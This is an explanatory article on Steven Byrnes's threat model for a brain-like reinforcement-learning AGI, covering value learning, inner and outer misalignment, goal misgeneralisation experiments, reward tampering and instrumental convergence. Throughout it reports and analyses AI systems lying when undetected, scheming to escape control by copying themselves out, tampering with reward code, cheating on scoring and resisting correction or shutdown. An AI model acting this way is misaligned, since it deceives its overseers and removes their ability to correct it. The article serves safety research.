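# Steven Byrnes's threat model of a misaligned, brain-like reinforcement learning AGI

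## The 2021 post and the kind of AGI it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could figure things out and carry out large projects as people and whole societies do. AGI safety researchers study how such a system might come to pursue goals its makers never intended, and how bad the result could be. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AGI safety in Boston as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, gave one detailed answer in *My AGI Threat Model*. He posted it on 25 March 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the field's discussion. The post describes a machine that learns from reward and plans ahead, roughly as Byrnes thinks the human brain does, and explains how such a machine could lead to catastrophe.

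The post responded to a complaint that accounts of AI risk were vague. Rohin Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people get to AGI, and a risk model, which explains how the AGI then causes an existential catastrophe. Both must describe the same AGI, and Shah thought the field had no compelling example. The older picture of AGI as a maximiser of some utility function explained why a machine might seek power and resources, but not how anyone would build it. Deep learning offered plausible development models but no worked-out risk model. Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute raised a similar worry in a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, where he held that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny. Byrnes quotes his wish for a picture of the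 risk "grounded in reality".

Byrnes thought one recent attempt, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety From First Principles*, was excellent but less specific than what he had in mind. When he cross-posted *My AGI Threat Model* to the Effective Altruism Forum a day after first publishing it, he explained that he had taken safety ideas he liked, some old and some new, and recast them in terms of the AGI architecture he found most plausible. Many of the individual worries were therefore already in circulation, and Byrnes tied them to a single architecture.

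### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward over time. Reward scores the present moment. Value is a forecast: the total reward that the agent can expect from here on, with later reward counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The value V of a situation, or "state", s obeys the Bellman equation:

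V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward collected in s, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible outcomes given the agent's current behavior. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the state that follows.

Immediate reward and value can favor different actions. Abram Demski illustrated this in the comments on Byrnes's post with an agent that gets reward for being high up. For example, if γ = 0.9, the top of a slide that gives a reward of 1 now and nothing afterward has a value of 1. A platform that gives only 0.5, but gives it at every step, has a value of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The foot of a ladder one step below that platform gives no reward, but its value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An agent guided by value would therefore climb the ladder, while one that chased immediate reward would go to the slide.

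No agent knows these values at the start. A standard way to learn them is the temporal-difference (TD) update, which the agent applies after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and the agent's earlier estimate. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose α is 0.1 and every estimate begins at zero. The first step on the platform yields an error of 0.5 and raises its value to 0.05. The second yields an error of 0.5 + 0.045 − 0.05 = 0.495 and raises it to 0.0995. The estimate keeps rising toward 5, where the error is zero. The formula is also popular in neuroscience because some dopamine neurons respond much as the bracketed term predicts, as Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes.

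Byrnes's first draft blurred the distinction. It implied it was a problem that the value function would differ from the reward function. Demski objected that nobody wants the two to be equal, since a correct value function solves the Bellman equation for the given rewards and world. Byrnes agreed and changed the text to compare value with the *sum* of rewards.

### Inside the machine

The AGI in Byrnes's post uses *model-based* RL, meaning that it predicts the results of actions before taking them instead of learning values by trial and error alone. It has three learned parts: a world-model that represents how things are and predicts what will happen, a value function that rates how good a thought or plan is, and a planner (or "actor") that comes up with plans and carries them out. All three start from random weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and Byrnes pictures them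 acquiring common sense in "one ridiculously-long RL episode". He adds that several shorter episodes would not change the argument.

The fourth part is the reward function, which the post calls the "reward function calculator". The programmers supply this code. It might check whether someone is pressing a button on a remote control, or run camera footage through a classifier.

Suppose the reward code gives a reward whenever the machine prints the right answer to a mathematics problem. Given an equation, the planner might propose the thought "differentiate both sides". The world-model predicts the outcome, say a simpler equation, and the value function scores that prediction. If the score is high, the machine acts on the thought; otherwise the planner looks for another. After acting, the machine gets two kinds of feedback. Its next observations correct the world-model where the prediction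 was wrong, and the reward code checks the printed answer and outputs a number. If that number is higher than expected, some generalised form of TD learning raises the value of whatever the algorithm identifies as responsible, which with luck is the idea of differentiating both sides of equations like this one.

The agent chooses a plan using its existing values, and reward changes those values only afterwards. Replying to Demski, Byrnes compared the reward function to an outsider who occasionally edits the agent's utility function. On this account, the agent wants whatever its value function currently rates highly, which may or may not include reward, much as some people are hedonists and others are not. It is also clearly goal-directed, since its designers built it to make plans and pick the ones it rates best, so Byrnes considers the long-running debate about what "goal-directedness" means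 moot for this design.

The value function in this AGI assigns value to concepts. Its inputs are the world-model's latent variables, which are internal summaries of what is going on, rather than raw pixels or sounds. The planner's plans are made of these concepts, so the value function has to take them as input to compare one imagined future with another. In Byrnes's example, a person can like football because "football" is a concept in their world-model. Nobody can like, or plan to bring about, a sensory pattern they have never conceived of, even if they would find it rewarding when they encountered it.

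Demski doubted that ordinary neural networks would store a separate value for every abstract concept. That design suits systems that do explicit probabilistic reasoning, whereas a typical network would compute the value as one more output from its overall state. Byrnes agreed and made a weaker claim instead, that "She is differentiating both sides of the equation" can have a different value from "She is writing down a bunch of funny symbols" even though the camera image is the same. This is enough for his purposes because the machine's motivations still depend on how it understands a scene.

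The value function can also rate a plan by its expected outcome or rely on value stored from past experience. Someone who puts on shoes while picturing the candy at the end of the trip is doing the first. After many trips, the shoes themselves acquire a stored value, and the person reaches for them without picturing anything. Byrnes thinks that the brain does both and that most of the danger lies in the first, where the machine evaluates a plan by its eventual consequences.

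### Why expect this design?

Byrnes's first reason is that the AGI in the post looks like a natural extension of existing work. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero already learned its own model of a game, estimated values and planned with both. His second reason is that he believes human intelligence works in more or less this way. If so, people can be confident that the design is capable of general intelligence, as they can't be with an untried design. Researchers may also reach it by two routes, with machine-learning engineers improving systems like MuZero and neuroscientists working out how the brain's learning algorithms operate. In 2022, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he still likened the safety-relevant side of brain-like AGI to "actor-critic" model-based RL, in which one component proposes and another evaluates.

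The argument from the brain supports the claim that such a machine is possible, but gives much less support to the claim that it will arrive before rival routes such as large language models succeed. It also depends on a contested reading of neuroscience, which Byrnes has kept revising. According to the January 2026 version of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the striatum (a set of structures beneath it) and the cerebellum. On this hypothesis, the outputs of these regions at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. The hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth according to rules set by evolution, and they supply the rewards that train the rest. Byrnes calls the first group the Learning Subsystem and the second the Steering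 Subsystem. In July 2024 he narrowed the claim by removing the pallidum, a region he had earlier included in the Learning Subsystem.

Learning "from scratch" still leaves genes to specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, but not, on this view, what the cortex comes to know. Some of the evidence comes from newborns. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Evidence from later infancy is harder to interpret because a three-month-old has already had some four million waking seconds to learn. The cerebellum provides further evidence. It contains about 50 billion granule cells whose local connections appear to be random, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify them one by one. Any circuit downstream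 of random connections has to learn what to do with them. However, Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that it explained one fact after another, which is much harder for an outsider to check than the wiring.

Byrnes has sorted the field into camps, though he admits that the sorting is a caricature. His own side includes connectionist neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly, who has explicitly endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch, and probably Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who contrast a "new" brain with an "old" one. George Ellis and Mark Solms come closest to his view in their 2017 book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*. The opposing side includes evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind comes with evolved modules, and Joshua Tenenbaum's school of computational cognitive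 science. It also includes people who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", with a cortex that starts life partly trained. Byrnes suspects that most neuroscientists have never thought about the question in these terms.

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* supports the claim about reward with a thought experiment in which MuZero's reward is fixed at zero. MuZero would then produce random outputs forever, and would never start to pursue a goal such as justice. This makes a fair case that such a learner needs a source of reward, but it cannot show that the source in humans is the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes supports that claim with evidence from rodents. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression and others that orchestrate parenting, and he expects the same of humans.

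Newer anatomical data fit this picture. Asterisk cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) interprets the same pattern across recent cell atlases as a sign of a learning subsystem built from repeated modules and a separate steering subsystem. We would expect this pattern if evolution put its specific instructions in the steering parts. But a count of cell types does not show whether a newborn's cortex already contains any knowledge, which is where Pinker and Byrnes disagree. If Pinker's side is right, engineers could still build the machine in the 2021 post, but the brain would no longer prove that a general learner plus a reward signal is enough.

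### Does the machine keep learning after release?

Byrnes assumes that the three learned parts go on changing while the system is in use, which engineers call online or continual learning. He thought this close to unavoidable, for three reasons:

- An AGI has to be able to pick up a new idea in conversation and refer back to it indefinitely, which requires a changing world-model.
- The new idea is of little use until the machine learns when to apply it. Someone who has just heard of differentiating both sides must find out by experience where the trick pays off, so the value function has to change as well.
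- Large problems break down into smaller ones. If the machine wants a better microscope and realises that a smaller laser would make one possible, something must mark "inventing a smaller laser" as worth pursuing in its own right.

Demski found the assumption implausible because RL itself had become mainly offline, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had convinced people that the best way to get online learning was "massive offline training". A model trained on enough variety learns how to learn, so it can absorb new information within a conversation even though its weights stay fixed. Demski thought this explained how a model could pick up an idea in conversation, and that an added memory could let it recall the idea later. Demski found the two arguments about the value function more interesting, but thought that new architectures might well address them without true online learning.

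Byrnes had set out his fuller case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. A person working on a hard problem learns things in the first five minutes that they need in the next five, and the same brain algorithm does both the learning and the solving. A model with fixed weights would need a second way to build up knowledge, separate from the algorithm that trained it, so its developers would have to solve the core problem of AGI twice. It is also unclear how training would produce this second way. If the task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions on it, the more biology the model already knows, the less pressure training puts on it to learn from the book. Byrnes called this argument "probably the weakest link" in that part of his case.

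Demski's description of current practice is still accurate. Asterisk reports that no AI system learns fully continuously, and that a model's store of knowledge is fixed once training ends. Language models have nevertheless advanced enormously since GPT-3, so very useful AI has turned out not to require continual learning. But Byrnes's claim was about AGI, and he still holds it. When he revised his series in January 2026, he said that language models fell far short of being able, for example, to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Continual learning matters to the threat model because a machine whose values keep changing after release can pass every test beforehand and still develop different goals later.

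### The part that few people work on

In the post, Byrnes describes an open problem, which is what code to put in the reward function so that the system stays under human control all the way up to "super-powerful" AGI. He said he was one of a small number of people working on it, while "orders of magnitude more" were working on the three learning modules. He therefore predicted that by the time the learning modules are good enough for AGI, most researchers will still be using very simple rewards, such as credit for correct answers to mathematics problems. He made an exception for rewards that improve performance, such as a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations, because researchers have good reason to keep refining those.

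*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* adds a reason drawn from engineering. Inventors of flying machines studied how wings work and then built their own, rather than breeding generations of candidate aircraft. Byrnes expects engineers to do the same with the cortex, working out its learning algorithm and writing something like it by hand. He thinks they will have little reason to copy the parts of the brain that compute reward, since an AGI has no heart rate to regulate and no need to flinch from spiders. They will instead use whatever reward function is easiest.

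Simple rewards would produce machines with goals that no human wants, and Byrnes expected nobody to sell those machines as household robots. Researchers could still use them to publish striking papers, win funding and further improve the learning algorithms, so the usual pressures of research would not correct the problem early. He expected that more researchers would later work on control, and that they would proceed by trial and error. Some would try rewards that sound reasonable, such as human approval of the machine's written output, while others would try rewards that don't even sound safe, such as one given whenever the owner's bank balance goes up.

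Byrnes gave no figures for the imbalance, and the forecast concerns a stage of development that the kind of AGI he describes has not reached. The Asterisk essay, whose author is sympathetic to his programme, makes a similar claim about the present: AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, while the question of which training signals to use "remains deeply underexplored".

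## How the agent's goals can depart from the reward and from human intent

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes describes two ways training can go wrong. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the learned value function and the summed reward. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the reward function and what its designers want. He expects both by default, even if the programmers are smart and careful.

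### Two functions with different inputs

Byrnes's opening argument for inner misalignment is that the value function takes concepts as input while the reward function takes whatever data the programmers choose, so each can evaluate some things the other can't. For example, only the reward function can evaluate a sensory pattern that nobody has yet conceived of. But a person can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, which no pain or taste detector in the brainstem could score. People can also have feelings about brain surgery that would change what they find rewarding, and an AGI could conceive of a similar plan to change its own reward code. To evaluate thoughts like these, the reward function would itself have to be an AGI that reads the thoughts of the one in training, and Byrnes doesn't count on anyone making that work.

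Demski's point that values need only solve the Bellman equation weakens this argument, because a value function can satisfy the equation even if its inputs differ from the reward function's. Similarly, a weather forecast and a rain gauge have different inputs, but the forecast is good if it predicts the gauge's reading. Even the thought "the universe is infinite" can have a correct value in this sense, which is the reward an agent can expect after having it.

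Training may still fail to find the correct forecasts. An agent in a small world can try everything often enough to get its values right, but a machine that keeps inventing concepts and plans will always have values for things it has never tried, and reward corrects those values only after it acts. In *Reward Function Design*, a December 2025 post, Byrnes points out that this is too late for some plans, such as smuggling a copy of the agent out of the lab or editing the reward function. Demski proposed a test that takes this into account by requiring that an aligned value function almost never make a catastrophically bad prediction, however good its predictions are on average. Asked whether values will converge on the summed reward, Byrnes answers "Maybe sometimes (especially with simple reward functions), but not reliably".

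### Five ways for values to go wrong

Byrnes lists five partly overlapping problems. One is that the reward is ambiguous, because many value functions can fit the same reward history but assign different values to new situations. His example is the difference between a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying.

In a made-up example, an agent in training tells ten lies, is caught by its overseers each time, and gets a reward of −1 for each lie. These rewards fit "lying is bad" and "being caught is bad" equally well. The agent then has a chance to tell an undetectable lie that would bring about something it values at +0.5, while telling the truth would bring it nothing. If it has learned that lying is bad, it scores the lie at −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and refuses. If it has learned that being caught is bad, it scores the lie at 0 + 0.5 = +0.5 and lies.

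More training can make matters worse. If the agent that dislikes lying nevertheless lies once and nobody notices, the reward is 0 and no reward follows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the temporal-difference update then moves its value for lying from −1 to −1 + 0.1 × (0 + 1) = −0.9. After seven consecutive undetected lies the value is about −0.48, which no longer outweighs a gain of 0.5. The values of the agent that dislikes being caught don't change, because it expected no penalty for an undetected lie and got none. Its values therefore pass the Bellman test and the honest agent's fail it, although the designers would much prefer the honest agent's values. This makes "inner" misalignment an awkward label for the example, since the reward function never measured lying.

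The learning algorithm can also make mistakes in credit assignment, where it infers which thought or action made a reward higher or lower than expected. Byrnes recalls a story about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, when she was coming down with the flu. An AGI would not be trying to avoid such errors, at least at first, because it gets its motives through credit assignment.

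Desires can also compete with each other. Byrnes likes candy and also likes the idea of being healthy. When he isn't hungry and his desire for candy is weak, he can act on his desire for health and permanently settle the conflict by throwing all the candy out. Similarly, designers who want an AGI to balance several motives could end up with one that acts on a single motive, and they might not be able to predict which. Byrnes mentions Stuart Armstrong's case for giving the machine one consistent utility function instead. But what people see as a single goal may correspond to several concepts in the machine's world-model, and those can compete as well.

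An AGI's goals can also become unclear or change when its understanding of the world changes, which the field calls an ontological crisis. An AGI with the goal "do what I want you to do" may at first think of its programmer as a single rational agent. Later it learns that people have contradictory wants that vary with the situation, and it's no longer clear what the goal refers to. Such a crisis can happen at any time. Byrnes imagines an AGI that is scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book, decides that everything has a mind and stops valuing human lives above those of ants.

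Finally, an agent that understands its own motivation may manipulate the training signal to protect its current goals. People do this when they leave their phone across the room so that they are less tempted by Facebook. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an addictive drug: the brain's reward function would give it a high reward, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This is admirable in a person, but if an AGI can do the same, it is a problem for a programmer who relies on reward to correct the AGI. Corrigibility would seem to solve this problem, but nobody yet knows how to instil it, and the agent would still lack it early in training.

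Nearly all of these examples come from human life. If the brain is a reinforcement learner of the kind Byrnes describes, they show that such failures happen in at least one such learner, but not how common or severe they would be in an engineered system.

### Two ways for the reward to go wrong

The outer problems begin when programmers have to express what they want as code. They can't refer directly to a common-sense idea such as "helpful", so they have to measure something simpler. Strongly optimising that measure can lead far away from what it stood for (Goodhart's law). For example, a system that earns points when its program passes a set of tests can replace the tests with code that always reports success. Human feedback could keep correcting the reward, but it is expensive, and people can't always tell whether an action was right, let alone whether the agent did it for the right reason.

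Designers may also add rewards to make the AGI more capable. A machine probably needs something like curiosity to learn well, so they might reward it for exploring or for finding new patterns. That reward would also shape its values. Byrnes wonders whether the result might be an AGI that loves inventing and solving ever harder mathematics problems, and would use up all the resources it could reach to keep doing so.

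Even in 2021, Byrnes doubted that dividing the problem into inner and outer alignment helped much in finding a solution. The approaches he thought most promising, such as locating human values inside the world-model, would connect the designers' intentions directly to the agent's values.

### Would the agent go after the reward itself?

Any reward history fits the interpretation that the reward signal itself is what is good. An agent that learns this will "wirehead", or pursue the signal instead of what it was meant to encourage. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would do so under a few assumptions.

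Michael Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent doesn't know how its actions affect the world, so it has to work out what produces the reward. It might be the number on the box, or it might be the number that reaches the computer. The two are equal as long as the equipment works, but if someone held a card marked "1" in front of the camera, the reward would be 1 whatever the box displayed. No observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward depends on the number that reaches the computer, so an agent that plans for long-run reward has reason to take control of the equipment.

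Byrnes agrees about the ambiguity, but he told Demski that although the agent "could want to wirehead", it "doesn't have to", because it rates plans with its current value function. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* gives the example of someone who thinks the moon is wonderful and learns that a supervillain plans to blow it up. He would not try to make himself believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he judges that plan by what he cares about now. One reader replied that humans fail at this all the time.

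In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen argues against the view that a capable agent need not try to maximise reward. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to form hypotheses about where reward comes from and act on them. Cohen sees no reason why an agent that had learned to do this in games wouldn't try the same strategy elsewhere and find that it works. When critics pointed out that humans mostly don't chase their own dopamine, he replied that humans are not pure reinforcement learners, since they have innate drives such as sexual attraction.

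The disagreement depends on what the planner is built to maximise. Cohen's argument is strongest for an agent that chooses whichever actions it predicts will bring the most reward. In Byrnes's design, the outcome depends on what the agent already values by the time it understands where its reward comes from. Values that deter it from tampering with its reward may not last, because further training keeps shifting them toward whatever predicts reward best. The design might also be changed to remove the incentive to tamper. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, studies when an agent has this incentive and how to prevent tampering. Demski suggested letting the planner consult the reward code directly instead of learning to predict its output, but added that hard-coding the reward is also "asking for trouble".

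Existing systems provide a little evidence. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some of the models then rewrote their own reward code without being trained to. They did so in fewer than 1% of trials, and further training against such behavior didn't eliminate it. The result shows that a habit of small cheats can extend to reward tampering, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such tampering, because the sequence of tasks was artificial.

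### Experiments on learned goals

For several years, researchers have seen agents learn the wrong goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the classic CoinRun experiment, in which agents played a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when this can happen, using the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns nearly as much as "go to the cheese". If the score for each maze runs from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. A training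 method that accepts any average score within 0.01 of the best can stop there. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes after release, and the mouse loses at least 0.5 in each of those, its average score is at least 0.45 below the best.

Their remedy is an adversary that keeps choosing the mazes where the mouse does worst compared with the best possible mouse. They proved that an ideal version of this training prevents the problem. In their experiments, existing versions were more robust than standard training but still sometimes failed. The method also needs a reward function that scores the unusual cases correctly. It can help when an agent learns to seek corners instead of cheese, but not when it learns to avoid being caught instead of learning not to lie, because an undetected lie earns the same reward as the truth.

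The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in 8-by-8 mazes. An agent received +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 had a second round of training with a goal that could differ from the first. Brown and Young then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 runs per pair.

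Although training had not specified how the agents should choose, their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 89.73% of held-out test pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features that an agent learned to value in the first round kept some of their appeal after the second, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably. This supports Byrnes's claim that reward underdetermines values and that the history of training determines the rest. But these small agents react to images in a toy world, whereas his AGI would make plans with a learned world-model.

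Recent evidence on flawed rewards comes mainly from language models, and the rate of cheating depends heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites METR, an evaluation organisation whose researchers saw frontier models exploit the scoring in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% on research engineering tasks. It also cites a benchmark of 13 models on which the newest Claude models never cheated and DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. Developers can evidently reduce the kinds of cheating they know how to detect, but Byrnes's later work concentrates on the kinds they can't detect.

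### "Behaviorist" rewards

In 2025 Byrnes drew a stronger conclusion from the lying example. He argues that all "behaviorist" reward functions will eventually make a brain-like AGI scheme, meaning that it would pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on the agent's visible behavior and the state of the world. Almost every reward in the literature is of this type, including game scores and reward models trained on human ratings. He makes this argument in the July post *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, which condenses his much longer *Self-dialogue* from February.

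Overseers can't catch every violation, so a behaviorist reward punishes rule-breaking only when it is detected. Over many updates, the agent comes to dislike getting caught rather than breaking the rules. It may then come to see undetected rule-breaking as good in general, and one of the most useful forms would be sneaking a copy of itself onto the internet. If that copy had money and computing power, it could help the agent score well on almost anything the reward function measures.

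Setting traps, in which the AGI is offered fake opportunities to misbehave and punished for taking them, may teach it which attempts fail without changing what it wants. Byrnes compares this to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts but wants to be free as much as ever. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, he will walk out. The agent might also learn "follow the rules unless nobody will notice", even though "follow the rules" is simpler. Byrnes points out that game-playing systems can already learn exceptions, for instance that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

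Byrnes admits that the argument isn't conclusive, because RL algorithms don't generally find the best possible strategy. After comments from Rohin Shah, he also gave less weight to a passage about a gradual progression from minor evasions to outright scheming, and granted that AI assistants might catch enough misbehavior to stop it. He still thinks that imperfect monitoring would train an agent to avoid being caught. The numerical example shows another gap in the argument. An agent that dislikes lying will turn down the undetectable lie, so it may never have the experiences that would wear the dislike away.

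### When to stop changing the agent's desires

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes discusses how an AGI could avoid experiences that would change its desires, just as he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. This is good if its desires are already what the programmers want, and bad if they aren't.

The post replaces the inner and outer problems with a question about how long reward should shape the agent's desires. If it does so for too long ("over-sculpting"), the desires fit the reward function so well that the agent exploits every flaw in it. Byrnes's example is an AGI that gets good feedback from people by kidnapping their families. Programmers could stop updating the agent's desires at some point while its world-model keeps learning. But if they stop too soon ("under-sculpting"), the agent keeps whatever desires it picked up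 early on, much as Brown and Young's agents did. It must also apply concepts such as "human flourishing" to situations that nobody foresaw, with no further reward to guide it. Byrnes considers under-sculpting the more serious danger. He doesn't think there is a safe moment in between, because an agent might learn "don't get caught" before it learns "don't mislead people". People get visibly annoyed when they catch a lie, which makes "don't get caught" easier to learn.

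He thinks human compassion avoids the dilemma by updating selectively. If an all-powerful being offered to buy his spouse a bubble tea in exchange for his pressing a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens, he would refuse, even if nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. The reward here depends on what he is thinking, so it isn't behaviorist. On his hypothesis, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are physically present, and stops revising what it has learned when they are absent. People therefore don't gradually learn that it's fine to betray a friend who is out of sight. One commenter doubted that instinct explains so much of morality. The commenter noted that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and had no objection to slavery, which suggests that much of morality comes from culture and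 reasoning.

### Reward function design

*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) proposes a research field based on these ideas. A reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has an enormous effect on what the agent does. If programmers swapped the rewards for winning and losing in the game-playing program AlphaZero, it would become superhumanly good at losing. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page RL textbook has only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where AI-minded researchers study how the cortex learns and neglect the innate drives that train it. He wants people to work out how those drives produce compassion and respect for norms, and whether something similar could work in an AGI. He also acknowledges that "inner" and "outer" misalignment, as he defines them, assume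 behaviorist rewards, so the terms are less useful for rewards that depend on thoughts. Such rewards don't guarantee safety. Curiosity is one of them, and he believes it makes alignment harder.

By mid-2026 Byrnes was trying to apply two human drives to AGI in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. He expects that on its own it could lead an AGI to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that others approve of you, and in people it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes worries that this drive, like a penalty for lying, might only discourage dishonesty that could be caught. When he is tempted to be dishonest, he thinks of the shame of getting caught, and a superintelligence might know that nobody could catch it. But people can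 also be moved by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whose approval they can't get by deceiving anyone. He went back and forth for a long time on whether the worry was a real problem.

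## From misaligned goals to catastrophe

An AGI with the wrong goals need not lead to disaster if its makers notice in time and can switch it off. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes makes six assumptions that together rule out this easy remedy:

1. The AGI's values are at least sometimes misaligned, and it resists correction.
2. More and more groups can train such an AGI, and it is hard to monitor or stop them.
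3. Nobody has a widely accepted argument that this kind of AGI can't have safe values.
4. There is no easy, low-risk way to find out whether a proposed method of control works.
5. No safer design exists, or developing one would take many years and many new insights.
6. Misaligned AGIs that copy and improve themselves could do terrible harm, even if some people eventually build aligned ones.

He gives reasons for each, though they are not equally strong.

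### Why an AGI would resist correction

Training can easily produce values that nobody intended, but a separate argument is needed to claim that the AGI would also fight correction. Byrnes relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to favour the same means. Whether an agent wants to cure diseases or collect stamps, it will usually do better if it stays running, keeps its goals, copies itself and gains power. In 2021 Byrnes claimed that this applies to "most possible value functions". He reasoned that a value function assigns value to concepts, and most concepts (he suggests picking a random word in the dictionary) refer to lasting patterns in the world. An agent that values such a pattern could always make more of it or make the pattern more certain to last.

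Byrnes's example shows how small the original error could be. A programmer wants an AGI to do what he wants, and he also very much wants climate change solved. If training works perfectly, the AGI works on climate change only because he wants it to, and drops the project if he asks. If training goes slightly wrong, the AGI may come to want climate change solved for its own sake, which would give it a reason to stop him from switching it off before the job is done. Byrnes thinks this error is likely because the human brain doesn't seem to have a built-in distinction between means and ends, which is how shoes that lead to candy can become attractive in themselves. The AGI might still want to obey its programmer as well, but a single misaligned desire could be enough to cause a catastrophe if it suppressed the others.

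The dictionary argument is the weakest part of this. It counts possible goals, but training doesn't pick goals at random, and a person can value football without wanting an unlimited amount of it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) and Turner and colleagues (2021), among others, have tried to prove that most goals lead to power-seeking. David Thorstad raises five challenges to such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that a rational agent must protect its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Their objection is less of a problem for Byrnes's argument, because his AGI doesn't need to follow a principle of rationality. Its planner picks whatever its current values favour, and those values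 will usually give a low score to a future in which someone has replaced them.

Byrnes has since narrowed the claim. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, also from 2021, he distinguished preferences about future states of the world from all other preferences. The January 2026 revision of his series, which he summarised in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, attributes instrumental convergence to preferences about the future, especially the future weeks or months away or later, because gaining power takes time to pay off. Suppose an AGI produces one unit a month of something it values, and could instead spend a month acquiring computers that would double its output from then on. Acquiring them would raise its output for the year from 12 units to 22, but it would produce nothing in the first month, so it has a reason to acquire them only if it cares about later months.

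An AGI with no such preferences would be safer, but Byrnes expects it to achieve little and lose out to a rival company's more ambitious AGI. He also thinks a powerful AGI need not care only about future outcomes. People care about the future but also about keeping a promise or acting decently today, and societies of such people developed language, science and a global economy. A brain-like AGI might have similarly mixed motives, though nobody knows how to produce them. The danger therefore depends much more on which values training produces than the 2021 wording suggested.

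The risk doesn't depend only on brain-like design. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make a parallel argument that AGI built by fine-tuning large pretrained models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, acquire misaligned goals that carry over to new situations, and seek power to achieve those goals.

Today, when an RL agent misbehaves, researchers turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent plans well enough to see the researchers' intervention as an obstacle. An AGI that thinks its programmers may edit it could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere, just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. Even if the AGI misbehaves openly and reproducibly, researchers may not know how to fix the cause.

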